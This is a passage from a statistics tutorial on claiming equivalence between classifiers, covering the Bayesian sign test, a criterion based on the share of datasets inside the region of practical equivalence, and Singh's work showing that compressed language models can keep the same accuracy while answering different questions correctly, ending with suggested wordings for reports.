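| 100 | >0.999 | <0.001 |

With 50 datasets, a researcher can be nearly certain both that "no practical difference" is the most common outcome and that it holds on fewer than three quarters of datasets.

AODE and hidden naive Bayes, which are equivalent according to the signed-rank test, are a real example of this. The sign test also gives them a P(rope) of about 0.96 on the accuracies in the mean-ranks paper, although half of the 54 differences are outside the rope. Someone who picked one of the two at random for a new dataset would therefore have a substantial chance of getting a classifier that is worse by a margin that matters.

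When none of the probabilities passes 0.95, Corani and colleagues suggest interpreting them by their ratios. They regard a ratio above 3 as positive evidence and one above 20 as strong evidence. For the C4.5 pair, the ratio of P(rope) to the probability that C4.5+m+cf is better is about 16. This is positive evidence on their scale, but it concerns the same question of which outcome is most common.

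### A criterion based on the share

The mean has a similar weakness. Suppose A beats B by 0.10 on half of about 270 datasets and loses by 0.10 on the other half. The 90% interval for the mean difference would fit inside ±0.01, so the equivalence test would pass even though the classifiers differ by 0.10 on every dataset.

Drug regulators distinguish these two kinds of claim. Average equivalence means that two formulations have nearly the same mean effect, and individual equivalence means that they have nearly the same effect in most patients. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* analyzes a study in which two groups of ten people took both formulations of a drug. Individual equivalence required at least 75% of the differences between individual measurements to lie within bounds corresponding to ratios of 0.80 and 1.25. The mean difference corresponded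 to a ratio of about 1.05, well inside the bounds, but neither of the paper's two tests established individual equivalence because the individual measurements varied too much.

The same idea works for classifiers. Let θ be the share of all datasets of this kind on which the difference lies within the rope. The researcher chooses a minimum share, say 75%, and claims equivalence only if

P(θ ≥ 0.75) > 0.95.

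In the Bayesian sign test, θ follows a Beta distribution whose parameters are the numbers of datasets inside and outside the rope, with the prior weight added to one of them. For C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf this is Beta(9.5, 5), and the probability that θ is at least 0.75 is 0.23. The probability that θ exceeds one half is 0.89, so these data aren't enough to firmly establish even that the variants perform alike on most datasets.

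The prior weight should go outside the rope here. If it is inside and all N differences are also inside, the second parameter of the Beta distribution is zero, which makes θ = 1 certain after only a few datasets. Moving the weight outside lowers the probability for the C4.5 pair from 0.23 to 0.15.

A researcher who prefers a frequentist test can use the binomial distribution. If exactly 75% of all datasets were in the rope, all 14 datasets in a sample would be in it 1.8% of the time, and at least 13 would be in it 10% of the time. A test at the 5% level therefore requires all 14 to be in the rope.

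| Datasets | Number that must be in the rope |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 27 |
| 54 | 47 |
| 100 | 83 |

With ten datasets or fewer, no result is good enough. AODE and hidden naive Bayes, with 27 out of 54, fall far short.

This criterion is demanding partly because noise in the cross-validated scores pushes some small differences out of the rope. Researchers who have the fold results can apply it to the hierarchical model instead. Each posterior draw in that model gives a probability that a new difference lies in the rope. The usual method counts the draws in which this probability is larger than the probability of falling on either side of the rope, but under this criterion researchers would count only the draws in which it exceeds 0.75. Of the three draws that Corani and colleagues use as an illustration, two count towards P(rope), but only one meets the stricter requirement.

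The minimum share, like the width of the rope, is a judgement that depends on how the classifier will be used. A team that will apply one classifier to hundreds of routine problems may accept 75%, because occasional losses will average out. A hospital that will use it for a single diagnosis should want a much higher share or, better still, a direct comparison on its own data.

The table puts the different analyses of C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf side by side, all with a margin of 0.01.

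| Analysis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nemenyi test | rank gap 0.036, CD 1.25 | no difference detected |
| Wilcoxon test | p = 0.40 | no difference detected |
| Two one-sided t-tests | p = 0.26 | equivalence not shown |
| Two one-sided Wilcoxon tests | p ≈ 0.2 | equivalence not shown |
| Bayesian sign test, s = 0.5 | P(rope) = 0.94 | no decision |
| Bayesian signed-rank test, s = 0.5 | P(rope) ≈ 0.8 | no decision |
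| Share of datasets in the rope | 9 of 14 | far below the 14 required |

The signed-rank test gives a lower P(rope) than the sign test because averaging any of the three largest gains (adult, lymphography and lung cancer) with the result on most other datasets gives a value outside the rope. Of the 105 pair averages, 59 are inside the rope, 38 favour C4.5+m+cf and 8 favour C4.5+m. The value of 0.8 is a normal approximation.

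### Simulated classifiers that are nearly equal

In 2017 simulations by Corani and colleagues with 50 datasets, the hierarchical Bayesian model correctly recognized equivalence in about 70% of repetitions when the true differences in accuracy were centred on zero, and in about 40% when they were centred on 0.005. The recognition rate rose with the number of datasets in both settings. For each dataset, the researchers generated cases with two informative features and gave each classifier only one of them. One feature allowed an accuracy of 0.90, and the other allowed 0.90 plus the chosen difference. They ran ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation on each dataset and repeated every experiment 500 times.

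These rates are probably optimistic for real classifiers. The true differences in the simulation came from a Cauchy distribution, which is a Student distribution with one degree of freedom. The hierarchical model assumes a Student distribution, so the simulated differences fit its assumption. Corani and colleagues call this an idealized situation. Real differences can be lopsided, and the same rates may not hold for them.

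The simulations also show how weak a claim of equivalence based on P(rope) can be. In the experiment centred on 0, about 80% of the true differences were inside the rope. In the one centred on 0.005, the share calculated from the Cauchy distribution is about 74%. If equivalence requires at least 75% of the true differences to be inside the rope, the second pair of classifiers should never count as equivalent, yet the analysis classed it as equivalent in about 40% of the runs. This wasn't a modelling error, because the model estimates which outcome is most common, and that was the rope by a wide margin.

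The stricter criterion would have greatly reduced power in the first experiment. Even if the researchers had known all 50 true differences exactly, at least 43 would have had to be in the rope, which happens in fewer than one run in five when the true share of differences in the rope is 80%. Showing that the share is above 75% when it is really 80% takes several hundred datasets. The criterion is practical only for pairs of classifiers that perform alike on almost every dataset, such as near-copies of the same program.

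### Equal scores and different predictions

Two classifiers with exactly the same accuracy on a dataset make the same number of errors, but they may make them on different cases. Compression reduces the precision of a language model's parameters so that it needs less memory, and developers often describe the result as practically equal to the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 question-by-question comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same test questions. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

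Among the 145, the median share of questions on which one model was right and the other wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, compression turned 34 correct answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy stayed the same, although the outcome changed on about a third of the questions. Singh notes that this case is atypical and that exact cancellation is more likely to occur by chance on a small test.

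The disagreement rate also determines how many test cases a claim of equal accuracy needs. On one test of 1,000 school mathematics problems, two compressed versions of the same model had accuracies 0.58 points apart, but exactly one of them was right on 17.66% of the problems. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, using

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √p_d / m]²,

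where p_d is the disagreement rate and m the margin. This formula is meant to give 80% power when the true difference is zero, but it gives only about 60%, because the interval can then miss the margin on either side. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 allows for both sides and raises the requirement to about 3,780 problems.

Inconclusive results were the most common in Singh's data. Of the 1,398 comparisons in the larger of his two collections, 4.9% showed equivalence within 2 points and 26.5% showed a significant difference. A few showed both, and 69.2% showed neither.

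Two classifiers with equal accuracy can disagree on individual cases, and whether this matters depends on the use. Someone choosing a classifier for a new project may care only about the total number of errors. But if a hospital replaces one classifier with another of equal accuracy, some patients who previously got the right result may now get the wrong one. The hospital should therefore check how often the two classifiers' predictions differ, which a score table doesn't show.

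### What to write

The unit of observation limits what an equivalence claim can cover. A test on the individual cases of one dataset compares two particular trained models. A test on repeated training runs, such as Knopov and Shvai's, compares two training methods on one benchmark. They point out that a method may happen to suit the benchmark, and that more runs neither reduce this effect nor reveal it. To support a claim about datasets in general, a test must use many datasets as its observations.

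The following wordings apply to a comparison on N datasets with a margin r.

| Result | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| Shared bar in a CD diagram, or p above 0.05 | "We did not detect a difference on these N datasets." |
| 90% interval for the mean difference inside ±r | "The mean difference is smaller than r." |
| P(rope) above 0.95 in the sign test or the hierarchical model | "On a new dataset, a difference within r is more likely than a practical advantage for either classifier." |
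| At least 75% of datasets in the rope, with probability above 0.95 | "The classifiers differ by no more than r on at least three quarters of datasets of this kind." |
| None of these, and no significant difference | "The data are inconclusive." |

The word "equivalent" is ambiguous on its own, because it could refer to the mean, the most common outcome or most datasets. Phrases like "on par" and "comparable performance" are also ambiguous and usually lack a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs practically as well as its original, and none had a numerical margin set in advance. Ten used only qualitative language, such as "negligible", and the other six cited a measured result, which the developers could not have fixed beforehand.

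He proposes that such claims should come with a margin, a paired test at that margin, the disagreement rate, the actual and required sample sizes, and the results on individual test cases. For a comparison across datasets, the corresponding information is the margin and the reason for it, N, the 90% interval for the mean difference, and the share of datasets inside the rope. The largest difference outside the rope is also worth reporting, with the name of the dataset, because it shows what a reader risks by treating the classifiers as interchangeable.

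For C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf, a paper could report: "Over 14 datasets, the mean AUC of C4.5+m+cf was 0.007 higher than that of C4.5+m (90% interval −0.002 to 0.016). The difference was within our margin of 0.01 on nine datasets and was largest on lung cancer, at 0.042. We can conclude neither that the variants differ nor that they are equivalent."
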